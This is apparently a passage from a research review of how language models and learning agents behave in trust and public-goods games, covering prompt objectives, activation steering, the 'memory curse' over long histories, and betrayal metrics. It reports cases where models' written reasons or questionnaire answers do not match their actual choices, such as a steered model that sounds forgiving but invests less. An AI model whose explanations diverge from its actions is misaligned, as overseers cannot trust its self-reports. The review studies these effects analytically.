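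Reasoning may still have affected the 2026 results for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado found that its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when they made it work through 15 steps before answering. Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think step by step, so its lower rate of cooperation in their test might come from the selfish goal, the reasoning or both.

Unlike the test by Xie and colleagues, the 2026 test also uses a prompt that lists bare payoffs without mentioning investing or sharing, and its trustee can't see what the investor did. The stated goal probably explains much of the fall in trust, but nobody can say how much from these studies alone.

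A direct test would run the same models on the same payoffs and change only the sentence about the objective. The alternatives could include giving no objective, serving the interests of a user whom the agent represents, and maximizing both players' combined points. Under the last objective, an investor that refuses to entrust the money has misunderstood the task, because entrusting it always raises the total. The test should also include newer models, since the most recent ones in these studies date from 2025.

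### Changing the model from the inside

Activation steering changes the numbers a language model computes as it generates text, without changing the prompt. Sun and Zhang (2026) used this method on Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in *Persona Vectors in Games*.

To find a direction for altruism, they collected answers to 50 moral dilemmas, some written under instructions to be altruistic and others to put self-interest first. They recorded the activations at one of the network's 28 layers and subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones. While the model played a game, they added a multiple β of the resulting vector to the activations at the same layer. A positive β pushes the model towards altruism, and a negative one away from it.

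In the dictator game, the model gave $15 of its $100 without steering and $55 when steered toward altruism at β = 3. So changing the model's internals can alter its generosity even when the prompt stays the same. Steering away from altruism worked less well. Below β = −2, the model began to give more again, and at extreme values in either direction its answers became incoherent.

For the trust game, Sun and Zhang built a similar vector for forgiveness and told the model that its trustee had previously returned nothing, with or without an apology. Surprisingly, stronger steering made the model sound more forgiving but invest less. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and proposed cautious sums of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the trustee's difficulties and stress the possible gains. A designer who used this vector to make an agent more trusting might therefore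 find that it invested less.

They also made vectors for what the model expects of others. These shifted its predictions about another player's generosity more than the vectors for its own behaviour did. Steering with them could help separate an investor's beliefs from its preferences, which a single investment can't do. If it raised investments in the trust game but not in the dictator game, the likely reason would be that the model expected the other player to return more.

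### Games the model has read about

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much information a model can already have about the test. In one run, the model gave the classic one-round solution, in which the investor sends nothing. In another, it calculated that sending money is profitable if the partner returns more than a third of the tripled amount. It then cited the share that people return in trust-game experiments as "around 1/3 to 1/2" and sent the full $10.

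Both answers rely on the literature, but they lead to opposite choices. The second also complicates comparisons with people, because a model that has learned the human averages may base its beliefs on them. Investors in the 1995 experiment lost money on average, so the results didn't quite justify that optimism.

Hiding the game's name helps only partly, because the model can still recognise the payoffs. A better check is to change the rules so that the textbook answer is wrong. The 40% minimum return described earlier would do this, and a model that still sends nothing under that rule is probably reciting that answer. Unusual endowments and multipliers also make recitation harder, but only if they change the right answer.

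Without the story, however, an agent may behave differently than it would in a realistic setting. An agent that refuses to choose A0 in a list of payoffs might still pay a supplier in advance. Running a bare version and a realistic one with identical payoffs would show whether the description changes the agent's choice.

### Reasons that don't match choices

Xie and colleagues asked models to write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount. They argue that because the amounts fit these explanations, the choices weren't random. That is reasonable, but a model that has just written about caution will tend to choose a small amount. The match doesn't show that the stated belief would have led to the same choice if the model hadn't written it down.

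Sometimes a model's text does not match its actions. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o correctly identified the action that paid more whatever the other player did, but then randomised to "stay unpredictable". Sun and Zhang's steered model used forgiving language but made smaller investments. An evaluator who scored only the text would have ranked it as more forgiving than the unsteered model.

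Questionnaires can mislead in the same way. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, a friendly conversation made GPT-4o report much more trust in its partner but barely changed its investments. Across the methods of building trust, questionnaire scores had little correlation with the behavioural measures, or even a strong negative one. A trust test should therefore first score what the model does with the money and treat its explanation as separate evidence.

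At least for recent models, the stated reasons are consistent with the refusals. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each explanation for 15 kinds of reason. In the baseline games, only Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning argued from trust or the common good, and only in a few responses. GPT-5.2 was also one of the players, so a second judge would make this result more reliable.

### What happened when the game continued

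In Li and colleagues' repeated game, a profit-maximizing o1-mini sent nothing at first, received nothing, and then cited that history as proof that sending is unprofitable. It never found out how its partner would respond to an investment, so even a program that returned everything couldn't get it to start sending, a problem that a single round can't reveal. Asking for more step-by-step reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek's models were more likely to try an early investment and adjust to the result. An experimenter can avoid the problem by making the first investment compulsory.

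Ou and colleagues also ran six-round games and found that their models responded little to what their partners returned. When the share returned rose by 10 percentage points, people raised the share they sent in the next round by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 hardly changed the share it sent, and Claude lowered its share by about 2 points. Claude's behaviour also changed erratically with the format. As a selfish investor, it sent 20% in a single round, 66% at the start of the six-round game and 18% when a die roll could end the game early.

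Xie and colleagues had judged GPT-4 more favourably. In 16 repeated games, it usually returned more than its partner had sent, kept a steady ratio between the two amounts and avoided frequent swings. They considered these patterns human-like. But a model that sends $5 and returns $7 in every round, regardless of what its partner does, would pass all three checks. To detect reciprocity, the experimenter has to change one player's behaviour partway through and see whether the other responds.

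## Measuring betrayal and recovery over repeated rounds

One round can show whether a trustee betrays an investor, but not whether the investor forgives the betrayal or how long that takes. Repetition also changes the trustee's incentives, since an investor who has lost money can refuse to invest again. We therefore need to know whether the game gives a selfish trustee enough reason to share before we count betrayals.

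### When sharing pays a selfish trustee

In the $5 game, a selfish trustee shares if the chance of another round is at least 0.5 and a betrayal ends the investor's trust for good. We can find this threshold for any binary trust game. As before, let the trustee get H by sharing, C by keeping everything and T when the investor doesn't trust. Sharing in every round earns at least as much as betraying once when

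H/(1 − δ) ≥ C + δT/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (C − H)/(C − T)

In the loan game, the trustee gets 20 by sharing, 100 by keeping everything and 0 without a loan, so δ must be at least 80/100, or 0.8. The corresponding payoffs in CoopEval's game are 10, 20 and 4, so δ must be at least 10/16, or 0.625.

| Game | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything | No trust | δ needed | Refusals needed at δ = 0.99 |
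|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser | 15 | 22 | 10 | 0.58 | 2 |
| CoopEval | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 | 2 |
| Loan (in thousands) | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 |

The last column shows that the investor doesn't have to refuse forever when the game is likely to continue. In CoopEval's game, a betrayal gains the trustee 10 points once, and each later refusal leaves the trustee 6 points worse off. At δ = 0.99, two refusals take away about 11.8 points on average, so the trustee loses by betraying even if the investor then trusts again. One refusal isn't enough to outweigh the gain, and in the loan game it takes five.

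A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the investor never trusts and the trustee always keeps everything, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, however long the game lasts. Low cooperation at δ = 0.99, though a poor outcome, therefore doesn't prove that the agents reasoned badly.

### What the agents know about the game

The prompt should state δ, the chance of another round, because agents need it to weigh future rounds against the present one. If games really end by chance, their lengths will vary widely. At δ = 0.99 the average is 100 rounds, but a quarter of games end within 29. In *Coopshift*, the prompt gives a 99% chance of another round, but every game runs for exactly 200 rounds and the models are never told this. The fixed length makes games easy to compare, but it also means the prompt isn't strictly true.

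Experimenters also choose the history length, which is the number of past rounds an agent can see. An agent that sees none can't respond to a betrayal. An investor that sees only the previous round can punish a betrayal forever by trusting only if that round contained both trust and sharing. The first betrayal then causes a refusal, and each refusal causes another. The investor needs to see further back to stop after two refusals.

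The order of moves also affects recovery. When the trustee moves second, the round ends if the investor refuses to invest, so the investor gets no new evidence about the trustee and only the investor can restart cooperation. In CoopEval's simultaneous version, the trustee can share while the investor is still refusing, which loses the trustee 2 points but shows a willingness to cooperate. Because of this difference, recovery times from the two versions aren't comparable.

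The prompt must make clear whether the partner stays the same across rounds, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes got this wrong in Li and colleagues' experiment. If partners change, a trustee can betray one investor and move on to the next without punishment, unless later investors know its reputation.

### Counting betrayals and recoveries

A single cooperation rate for both players mixes trust with trustworthiness, so the first step is to report each role separately. The other measures depend on the order of events.

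| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Trust rate | Share of rounds in which the investor trusts |
| Sharing rate | Share of the trustee's decisions that are to share |
| Betrayal rate | Of the rounds with trust, the share in which the trustee keeps everything |
| Retaliation rate | Of the betrayals with a round after them, the share that the investor answers by refusing |
| Forgiveness rate | Of the betrayals that led to a refusal, the share after which the investor trusts again within a set number of rounds |
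| Rounds to recovery | Number of rounds from a betrayal to the next round with both trust and sharing |

In a simultaneous game, a trustee who keeps everything may have expected the investor to refuse. Counting betrayals that come right after a round of trust and sharing separately helps, because the trustee then had good reason to expect more trust. The retaliation rate needs to be compared with how often the investor refuses after other rounds, since an investor who refuses 30% of the time after any round isn't retaliating. Games that end before cooperation recovers need their own count, because leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it was.

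This invented example shows why the order matters. Two pairs play ten rounds of CoopEval's game. The investor trusts (T) or refuses (R), and the trustee shares (S) or keeps everything (K).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, investor | T | T | T | T | R | R | R | T | T | T |
| Pair A, trustee | S | S | S | K | K | K | K | S | S | S |
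| Pair B, investor | T | T | R | T | T | R | T | T | R | T |
| Pair B, trustee | S | K | S | S | K | S | S | K | S | K |

Both investors trust in seven rounds, both trustees share in six, and each pair earns a combined 164 points. But trustee A betrays its investor in one of the seven rounds in which the investor trusts, while trustee B does so in four. Investor A ends with 72 points and investor B with 48. Investor B would have earned 52 by never trusting, given trustee B's choices.

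Trustee B looks as cooperative as trustee A because it shares whenever the investor refuses. Pair B recovers in two rounds after each of its first two betrayals, compared with four rounds for pair A. Fast recovery is a good sign only if betrayals are rare, and here it gives trustee B another chance to betray.

### When models see more of the past

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of the visible history affects cooperation. They used seven open-weight models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. Copies of the same model filled every role (self-play). In the prompt, they told each player that there was a 99% chance of another round with the same partner, and instructed it to maximise its long-run total and write out its reasoning before each choice. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and players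 could see between 0 and 80 of the most recent ones.

The trust game has the same stated rules and payoffs as CoopEval's, with both players choosing at the same time. The table shows how often the players cooperated, as a percentage of all choices by either player. The last two columns come from further tests with 80 visible rounds.

| Model | None visible | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 | 80, of which 78 replaced | 80, no written reasoning |
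|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.6 | 38.7 | 45.0 | 21.3 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 | not tested | 1.6 |
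| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 | not tested | 100.0 |

Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51.2% of its choices when it could see two past rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80. Cooperation also fell sharply in four other models, with the largest drop in GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse and count 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game as showing it. That count includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where its cooperation fell by only 3 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept cooperating at every history length above zero.

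When only one round was visible, the rates ranged from almost 0% to 100%. A model that copies the last round will keep repeating whatever happened at the start, which probably explains some of these extremes.

The models may have played a different game from the one described. Under the stated rules, the two payoffs never add up to more than 20, so the average per player can't exceed 10, but the reported average for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with 80 visible rounds is 10.03. The rewards make more sense if both players received the trustee's payoffs, with 20 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector. On that assumption, the cooperation rates with no visible history predict all seven models' average rewards to within about 0.02 points.

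That game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each player would gain by defecting whatever the other did. The paper's rewards for its actual prisoner's dilemma don't match the stated payoffs either, so the error may be in the accounting. Until someone resolves this, it's safer to treat these results as evidence about repeated cooperation than about investors and trustees. The selfish threshold is 0.625 either way, far below the 0.99 in the prompt.

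### Why a longer record can hurt

Including more past rounds in a model's prompt makes the prompt longer and keeps old defections in view. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were real, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rose from 9.5% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 6.9% to 97.4%. The prompt stayed the same length, so length can't explain the original decline in cooperation.

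The replaced histories also produced more cooperation than short ones. When Gemma-3-12B saw only the last two rounds, it cooperated 51.2% of the time. Adding 78 false rounds of cooperation raised this to 84%, and the other four models tested also cooperated more. So the false rounds did more than hide old defections. The models seem to follow the dominant pattern in the record, whether that is cooperation or defection.

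Gemma-3-12B's written reasoning fits this explanation. In round 3 of a game with two visible rounds, it cooperated after a defection because that might break the pattern. In round 256 of a game with 80 visible rounds, it kept "mirroring" a partner that had defected consistently. The partner was another copy of the same model, so each copy may have kept defecting because the other did.

In another test, one player could see two rounds of history and the other could see 80. The player with the longer history cooperated less in all five models tested, by between 10 and 28 percentage points. With Gemma-3-12B, the cooperation rates were 38.0% for the short history and 17.7% for the long one. But player 1 always had the short history, so if the roles had different payoffs, part of the gap could come from the role. Repeating the test with the histories swapped between the players would check this.

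Liu and colleagues suggest that long histories slow the recovery of trust. This is plausible, but they report cooperation rates, not the measures defined above. The same drop in cooperation could result from an earlier first defection, more frequent retaliation or less forgiveness. The recorded games contain every move, so a new analysis could distinguish these explanations without running the models again.

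### Reasoning and fine-tuning

When the prompt told the models to give only an action, without written reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time with 80 visible rounds, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-4-Scout also cooperated more. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-12B cooperated less, and Gemma's rate with two visible rounds fell from 51.2% to 5.7%. Mistral-7B's average rose, but its results varied too much between runs for the increase to mean much.

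The paper concludes that written reasoning generally makes the problem worse. But its main comparison uses a different game for each model, chosen because reasoning did the most damage in that game. In the trust game alone, the effect depends on the model.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game. They selected examples that discussed future consequences, regardless of the action chosen. In the trust game, which wasn't part of this training, cooperation rose from 37.8% to 92.1% with two visible rounds and from 34.8% to 100% with 80.

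They take this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. But 98% of the reasoning selected for its attention to the future ended in cooperation, so the model may just have learned to cooperate. Two copies that cooperate whatever happens would also score 100%. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the fine-tuned model against a partner that defects.

### How training changes repeated play

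*Coopshift* examines whether training makes the memory curse worse. It compares three versions of seven small model families. The base version has learned only to predict text, the fine-tuned version has also learned from example answers, and the aligned version has had further training on preferences or other rewards. Averaged over six games, including the trust game, increasing the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned ones and 11 in aligned ones. In the trust game alone, cooperation fell more in fine-tuned models than in aligned ones.

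In that game, the investor's 10 points become G points for each of the two trustees, who each return either r points or nothing. Because r is between 6 and 9, the investor profits only if both trustees return it. If both are equally likely to do so, the investor breaks even on average when that probability is 5/r, which is between 56% and 83%. If betrayal would end all future investments, a selfish trustee does at least as well by returning r when the chance of another round, δ, is at least r/G. This threshold ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 across the twelve versions, so the stated 99% chance is enough in all of them.

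*Coopshift* reports these results for the trust game, averaged over the seven families, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Aligned minus fine-tuned, one round | −3.9 points (8.5) |
| Aligned minus fine-tuned, repeated play with 40 visible rounds | +0.2 points (13.0) |
| Change in that difference between the two settings | +4.1 points (9.0) |
| Cooperation when the prompt announces the last round | 73.9% (11.9) |
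| Cooperation when another round has a 99% chance | 75.4% (9.5) |
| Effect of a likely next round, base models | −0.2 points (1.8) |
| Effect of a likely next round, fine-tuned models | +3.2 points (9.3) |
| Effect of a likely next round, aligned models | +1.5 points (8.0) |

The differences between aligned and fine-tuned models are small compared with the variation between model families. A selfish trustee should keep everything in the last round, since the investor can no longer punish it, but cooperation differed by only 1.5 points between a last round and one likely to be followed by another. On average, then, these models barely responded to the incentive that the δ threshold describes. The test used scripted past records and asked for one decision at a time.

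### When one score covers both roles

In most of its results, *Coopshift* averages the cooperation rates of all three players. Each player counts for a third, so the two trustees together make up two thirds of the score:

score = (investor's rate + first trustee's rate + second trustee's rate)/3

A score of 50% could mean that the investor always invests and each trustee returns money a quarter of the time. It could also mean that the investor never invests and each trustee would return money three quarters of the time, because the score counts a trustee's intention to return money even when the investor sends none. The first case has many betrayals, while the second has none because no money changes hands. The test of last-round instructions gives the investor and a representative trustee equal weight, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the others.

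*Coopshift* doesn't list trust-game rates for each training stage, but we can calculate them for one family, Nemotron-Cascade. The paper gives this family's average over six games and its average over the five games other than trust. The trust-game rate is six times the first average minus five times the second.

| Nemotron-Cascade version | One round | 2 visible rounds | 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
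| Base | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned | 34% | 62% | 48% |
| Aligned with human preferences | 24% | 60% | 39% |
| Further trained to follow instructions | 61% | 83% | 70% |
| Final version | 50% | 78% | 66% |

In this model family, cooperation fell after fine-tuning and partly recovered when later training rewarded following instructions. After fine-tuning, the models also cooperated less when they saw a longer history, and this effect persisted through later training.

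However, a base model's high cooperation rate may reflect a preference for one label rather than for cooperation. The base version of SmolLM2, another family in the study, chose the cooperative action more than 99% of the time in the other five two-option games, but in the traveler's dilemma it nearly always made the lowest claim, which is the least cooperative choice. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the label A0 stands for cooperation in the two-option games and for the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *Coopshift* orders its labels the same way, this model was probably just choosing A0. Swapping the labels would show whether it was. A model that always chose A0 wouldn't respond to history either, which would make the change after training look larger.

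### Betrayal when both players are tempted

In the "Trust Game" run by Yue and colleagues, language models play with different partners, and both players see the full history. The researchers report betrayal statistics and vary δ to test the effect of the horizon. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though, because defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating.

A betrayal rate has a different meaning here because either player can defect against a cooperator, and may do so out of fear that the other will defect too. Counting defections that follow mutual cooperation separately from those that follow a partner's defection would show which ones broke the cooperation.

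The threshold formula also applies to this game, with both players in the trustee's position. A lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. Permanent punishment can therefore sustain cooperation if δ is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3, an average game length of 1.5 rounds. Raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 would make the game longer without crossing that threshold. An experiment needs values of δ on both sides of the threshold to test whether models respond to the incentive.

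The main score, average payoff, can be high because a model cooperates successfully or because it exploits trusting partners, so the betrayal statistics are needed to tell which. Against a partner who always cooperates, a model earns 3 a round by defecting every time and 2 by cooperating.

### Meeting a different partner

A model that cooperates with copies of itself may do so unconditionally, or only as long as its partner cooperates. In self-play, both strategies produce unbroken cooperation, so there are no betrayals from which to measure retaliation or forgiveness. Distinguishing them requires pairing the model with a partner that defects.

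Low cooperation is just as hard to interpret. When a model plays against its copy, replacing the model changes both players and the history they create together. A model that is slow to resume cooperating after a betrayal may do badly against its copy but well against a partner that never betrays it.

*Coopshift* avoids part of this problem by giving different models the same scripted history. In one script, everyone cooperates for 20 rounds, and then only the tested model keeps cooperating. In another, nobody cooperates for 20 rounds, and then everyone starts to. Separate results for these scripts could show how models respond to betrayal and to an attempt at repair, but the published figures average them with 20 other conditions.

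A direct test of recovery compares two versions of a game with a scripted trustee. In the first, the trustee shares in every round. In the second, it keeps everything in round 10 and shares in all the others. The tested investor starts both versions with the same record of nine cooperative rounds, so any difference in trust after round 10 is a response to the betrayal. The payoffs suggest a benchmark for that response. In CoopEval's game at δ = 0.99, refusing twice and then trusting again is enough to make betrayal unprofitable. An investor who never trusts again loses 4 points in every remaining round, because it earns 6 by refusing when it would have earned 10 by trusting.

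A third version should have the trustee betray every third round, because an investor who forgives equally quickly in every case is easy to exploit. Researchers can test the trustee with a scripted investor that trusts for nine rounds, refuses once and then trusts again. They can then pair different models in both roles and report each combination separately. Seven models make 49 combinations, and self-play covers only seven of them.

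## Agents that learn to trust by playing

Researchers have also built agents that, unlike language models, start with no knowledge of trust games and learn only from payoffs. These agents either repeat actions that earned high payoffs or copy agents that have earned more. With the simplest learning rules, trust usually collapses.

### How learning destroys trust

In one version of the trust game, an investor either keeps $10 or sends it to a trustee, who receives triple the amount and returns half or nothing. If the investor sends the money and the trustee returns half, each ends up with $15. If the trustee returns nothing, the trustee has $30 and the investor has $0. If the investor keeps the $10, the trustee gets nothing.

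Each player estimates what each action earns and normally picks the action with the higher estimate. It then moves that action's estimate a fifth of the way towards the payoff it received. Suppose the investor knows that refusing pays $10 and starts with an estimate of $15 for trusting. The trustee starts with an estimate of $15 for each of its two actions.

| Round | Investor | Trustee | Investor's estimate of trusting | Trustee's estimate of sharing | Trustee's estimate of keeping |
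|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 1 | trusts | keeps | $12.00 | $15.00 | $18.00 |
| 2 | trusts | keeps | $9.60 | $15.00 | $20.40 |
| 3 | refuses | no move | $9.60 | $15.00 | $20.40 |
| 4 | trusts (a trial) | keeps | $7.68 | $15.00 | $22.32 |

In round 1 the trustee happens to keep everything, earns $30 and does it again. After two losses the investor values trusting at less than $10, so it stops investing. It tries investing once more in round 4, as learning agents occasionally do, and loses again.

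The trustee's estimates are accurate for a single round, since keeping everything does earn $30 whenever the investor trusts, but they leave out the effect on the next round. The trustee earns nothing in round 3, and this learning rule gives it no way to connect that with what it did in round 2.

Imitation leads to the same result, as it did in the simulations by Kumar and colleagues. Trustees who keep everything earn more than trustees who share, so others copy them. Investors who refuse then earn more than investors who trust.

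### When only the investor learns

The investor's problem is much harder when the trustee learns than when it has fixed habits. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) analyses and simulates the easier case. Its trustee returns a share s of the multiplied money with probability p, and otherwise returns nothing. By the earlier break-even rule, an investor with a multiplier of K should send everything if spK is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

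The simulated investors learned over 20,000 rounds which of eleven amounts to send. When the trustee returned half of the tripled money half of the time, the expected return per unit sent (spK) was 0.75, and the investors ended up sending nothing. When the trustee returned all of it half of the time, spK was 1.5, and they ended up sending everything.

In a harder version, both the share and the probability rose in proportion to the amount sent. A full investment still returned $1.50 per dollar on average, but an investment of half the endowment returned only 37.5 cents per dollar. An investor who tried small sums and gave up after the first losses would never discover that sending everything was profitable. The simulated investors avoided this mistake because their learning method, Thompson sampling, keeps trying amounts whose value is still uncertain.

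None of this explains why a trustee who also learns would share.

### Learning that looks ahead

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, let both players learn and gave them a way to value the future. Their agents use Q-learning, a method that stores a value for each action in each situation. Here the situation is what the two players did in the previous round. After each round, the agent updates the action it used:

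new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how fast new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ is the weight on future payoffs and plays the same role as the continuation probability δ in the earlier calculations. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the current payoff, like the players in the table above.

Two such agents took turns as investor and trustee, with the example's payoffs divided by ten. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, trust first collapsed as usual. After about 100 rounds, however, trustees no longer gained by keeping everything, because investors had stopped trusting them with anything. Trustees began to favour sharing, and after a delay investors began to trust again. Each change then made the other more profitable. In the end, trustees chose to share in nearly every situation, and investors trusted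 only if the trustee had chosen to share in the previous round.

Trust recovered only when α was small and γ was large. At α = 0.9, agents forgot their experience too quickly to learn from it, and at γ = 0.1, they valued future investments too little. Frequent random choices also reduced trust. Even with a small α and a large γ, behaviour took about a million rounds to settle. A simulation can run that many rounds, but no pair of people and few pairs of deployed agents will ever interact that often.

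The investor's learned policy is also rather lenient. If a trustee keeps everything once, then chooses to share while the investor is refusing, the investor refuses only once before investing again. If the roles stayed fixed, a trustee could do this every other round and earn $30, $0, $30, $0 and so on. That averages $15, the same as always sharing, and the money comes sooner. The investor's average would fall from $15 to $5. A more calculating trustee could therefore exploit an investor with this policy.

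The same arithmetic may explain another result. High levels of trust and sharing appeared when the trustee had to return less than about half of the multiplied money, and they disappeared above about 80%. Zheng and colleagues interpret these limits as a demand for fairness. But their agents cared only about their own payoffs, so incentives are a simpler explanation. Keeping everything gains the trustee the share ω that it would have returned, and each refusal then costs it the remaining 1 − ω. At γ = 0.9 and with fixed roles, the largest share worth returning is:

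| Refusals after each betrayal | Largest share worth returning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 63% |
| Permanent | 90% |

The simulated limits fall within this range. They should change with γ if incentives cause them, but not if a taste for fairness does.

In the same year, *Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported trust-game experiments with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network instead of a table to estimate the value of each action. The agents learned by playing each other repeatedly, without any data on human behaviour. Under certain conditions, their decisions were qualitatively similar to those of people in trust experiments. UNSW BusinessThink's *Building socially intelligent AI*, an article from the lead author's university, adds that the agents learned with fixed partners, and that cooperation depended nonlinearly on the length of their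 memory and the weight they gave to future rewards. The work by Zheng and colleagues involved the same factors. The qualitative similarity doesn't show that the agents sent or returned the same amounts as people, or that people come to trust in the same way.

### When trustees are under little pressure

Trustworthiness can also survive when selection against it is weak. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (Lim, 2020) simulated imitation in separate populations of investors and trustees, with no repeated encounters or reputations. With 50 investors and 50 trustees, the most common trustee strategy was to return nothing. When there were far fewer trustees than investors, average trust and trustworthiness rose to moderate levels. When payoffs influenced copying strongly among investors but only weakly among trustees, the most common combination was full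 trust and nearly full trustworthiness.

The reason is that luck matters more in small groups. Suppose every investor sends everything, and trustees either return half of the tripled money or keep it all. Under Lim's formula, with the selection strength used in the equal-sized case, one keeper among 50 trustees is 27 times as likely to take over a population of sharers as one sharer is to take over a population of keepers. Among 5 trustees, the ratio is only 1.3. Investors in a large population still respond to payoffs, so they trust more whenever the few trustees happen to be sharing.

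Trust arises differently here than in the Q-learning model, and it is more fragile because these trustees never earn more by sharing. If users or developers strongly favoured whichever trustee agents earned the most, the effect would disappear.

### Many partners

Zheng and colleagues' agents mostly met the same partner. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead matched 240 investors and 120 trustees at random every round, with roles fixed. Investors chose whether to invest one unit, and a trustworthy trustee returned half of the multiplied amount. Although all the agents used Q-learning, the investor invested and the trustee honoured the investment in an average of no more than about 21% of interactions at any setting.

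Investors differed in how heavily they weighed losses. Their break-even beliefs at a multiplier of 4.6 predict the order in which they took part:

| Investor type | Weight on losses | Probability of sharing needed | Successful trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 61% | 1.2% |
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 43% | 4.4% |
| Risk-seeking | 0.5 | 28% | 26.9% |

Trustees hardly learned to be trustworthy. At a multiplier of about 5.4, they honoured only 47% of investments, although betrayal raised their payoff by only about a fifth. Random matching probably explains much of this. An investor meets a particular trustee once in 120 rounds on average, and even the more patient trustees, with γ = 0.95, value a payoff that far ahead at 0.2% of its size. Betrayal didn't make investors less likely to invest next time, either. At a multiplier of 4.6, the risk-seeking ones invested about 60% of the time after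 both betrayals and successes.

With multipliers from 3.8 to 5.6, successful trust peaked at 9% to 19% soon after round 3,000 and fell to between 4% and 13% by round 12,000. In runs of 36,000 rounds, it kept falling at two settings and recovered late at a third. These agents also explored five times as often as Zheng and colleagues' agents and played far fewer rounds, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the two studies to random matching.

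Guo and colleagues also let past success change the multiplier, as when a thriving market attracts more business. This raised or lowered the rate of successful trust by at most 1.7 percentage points. In one case, at a multiplier of 3.3, the rate rose from 3.2% to 4.3% when the agents saw the environment change, even though their payoffs stayed the same. After the change, the agents were using parts of their tables that they had never updated, where they initially chose at random. A burst of trust after a change in what agents see may therefore mean only that they are no longer using what they had learned.

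### Rewards that fail

One possible remedy is to reward trustees for sharing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave investors this option in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*. An investor with one unit can refuse to invest, invest, or invest and pay extra to offer a bonus. The trustee receives the bonus if it returns a fraction r of the tripled investment, but the investor loses the extra payment even if the trustee keeps everything.

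Suppose r is 0.5, the extra cost is 0.1 and the bonus is 10. A trustee facing a rewarding investor gets 11.5 by sharing and 3 by keeping everything, so it should share. But the rewarding investor ends with 1.4, while a plain investor with the same trustee ends with 1.5. When everyone can meet everyone, investors therefore copy the plain investor and the rewards disappear. Trustees then get 1.5 by sharing and 3 by keeping everything, and trust collapses as before.

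Zhang and colleagues placed 90,000 agents on a grid, where each played with four neighbours in the other role and copied the nearest agents in its own role. This allowed clusters of rewarding investors and sharing trustees to survive. Trust emerged mainly where r was above 1/3, so that investors profited, and the bonus was above 3r, so that trustees gained more from it than they gave up by sharing. Moderate rewards helped, but excessive ones eventually encouraged trustees to keep everything. Raising the cost of rewarding, up to a point, could improve trust by making the clusters of rewarding investors more stable.

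A generous return can undermine trust too. If an investor has four trustees and one keeps everything, the investor gets 9r in total from the other three, compared with 4 from refusing to invest. When r is above 4/9, the investor therefore does better by continuing to invest. But the betraying trustee earns 3r more from this investor than its neighbours do, so they copy it, and betrayal has spread by the time the investor withdraws.

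### Trust as checking less often

All of these simulations measure trust by whether agents invest. Perret, Han and colleagues argue in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2026; preprint 2025) that this confuses trust with cooperation. Cooperation is an outcome and trust is one of its possible causes, so a measure that treats them as the same thing can't show whether trust increases cooperation. They don't think defining trust as a state of mind solves the problem, because nobody can reliably observe one in a person or a language model.

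Controls such as the dictator game distinguish generosity from investing in the hope of a return, but they don't distinguish an investor who checks every return from one who no longer feels the need to. Perret and colleagues define trust by this difference in behaviour: an agent trusts a partner when it checks the partner's actions less often.

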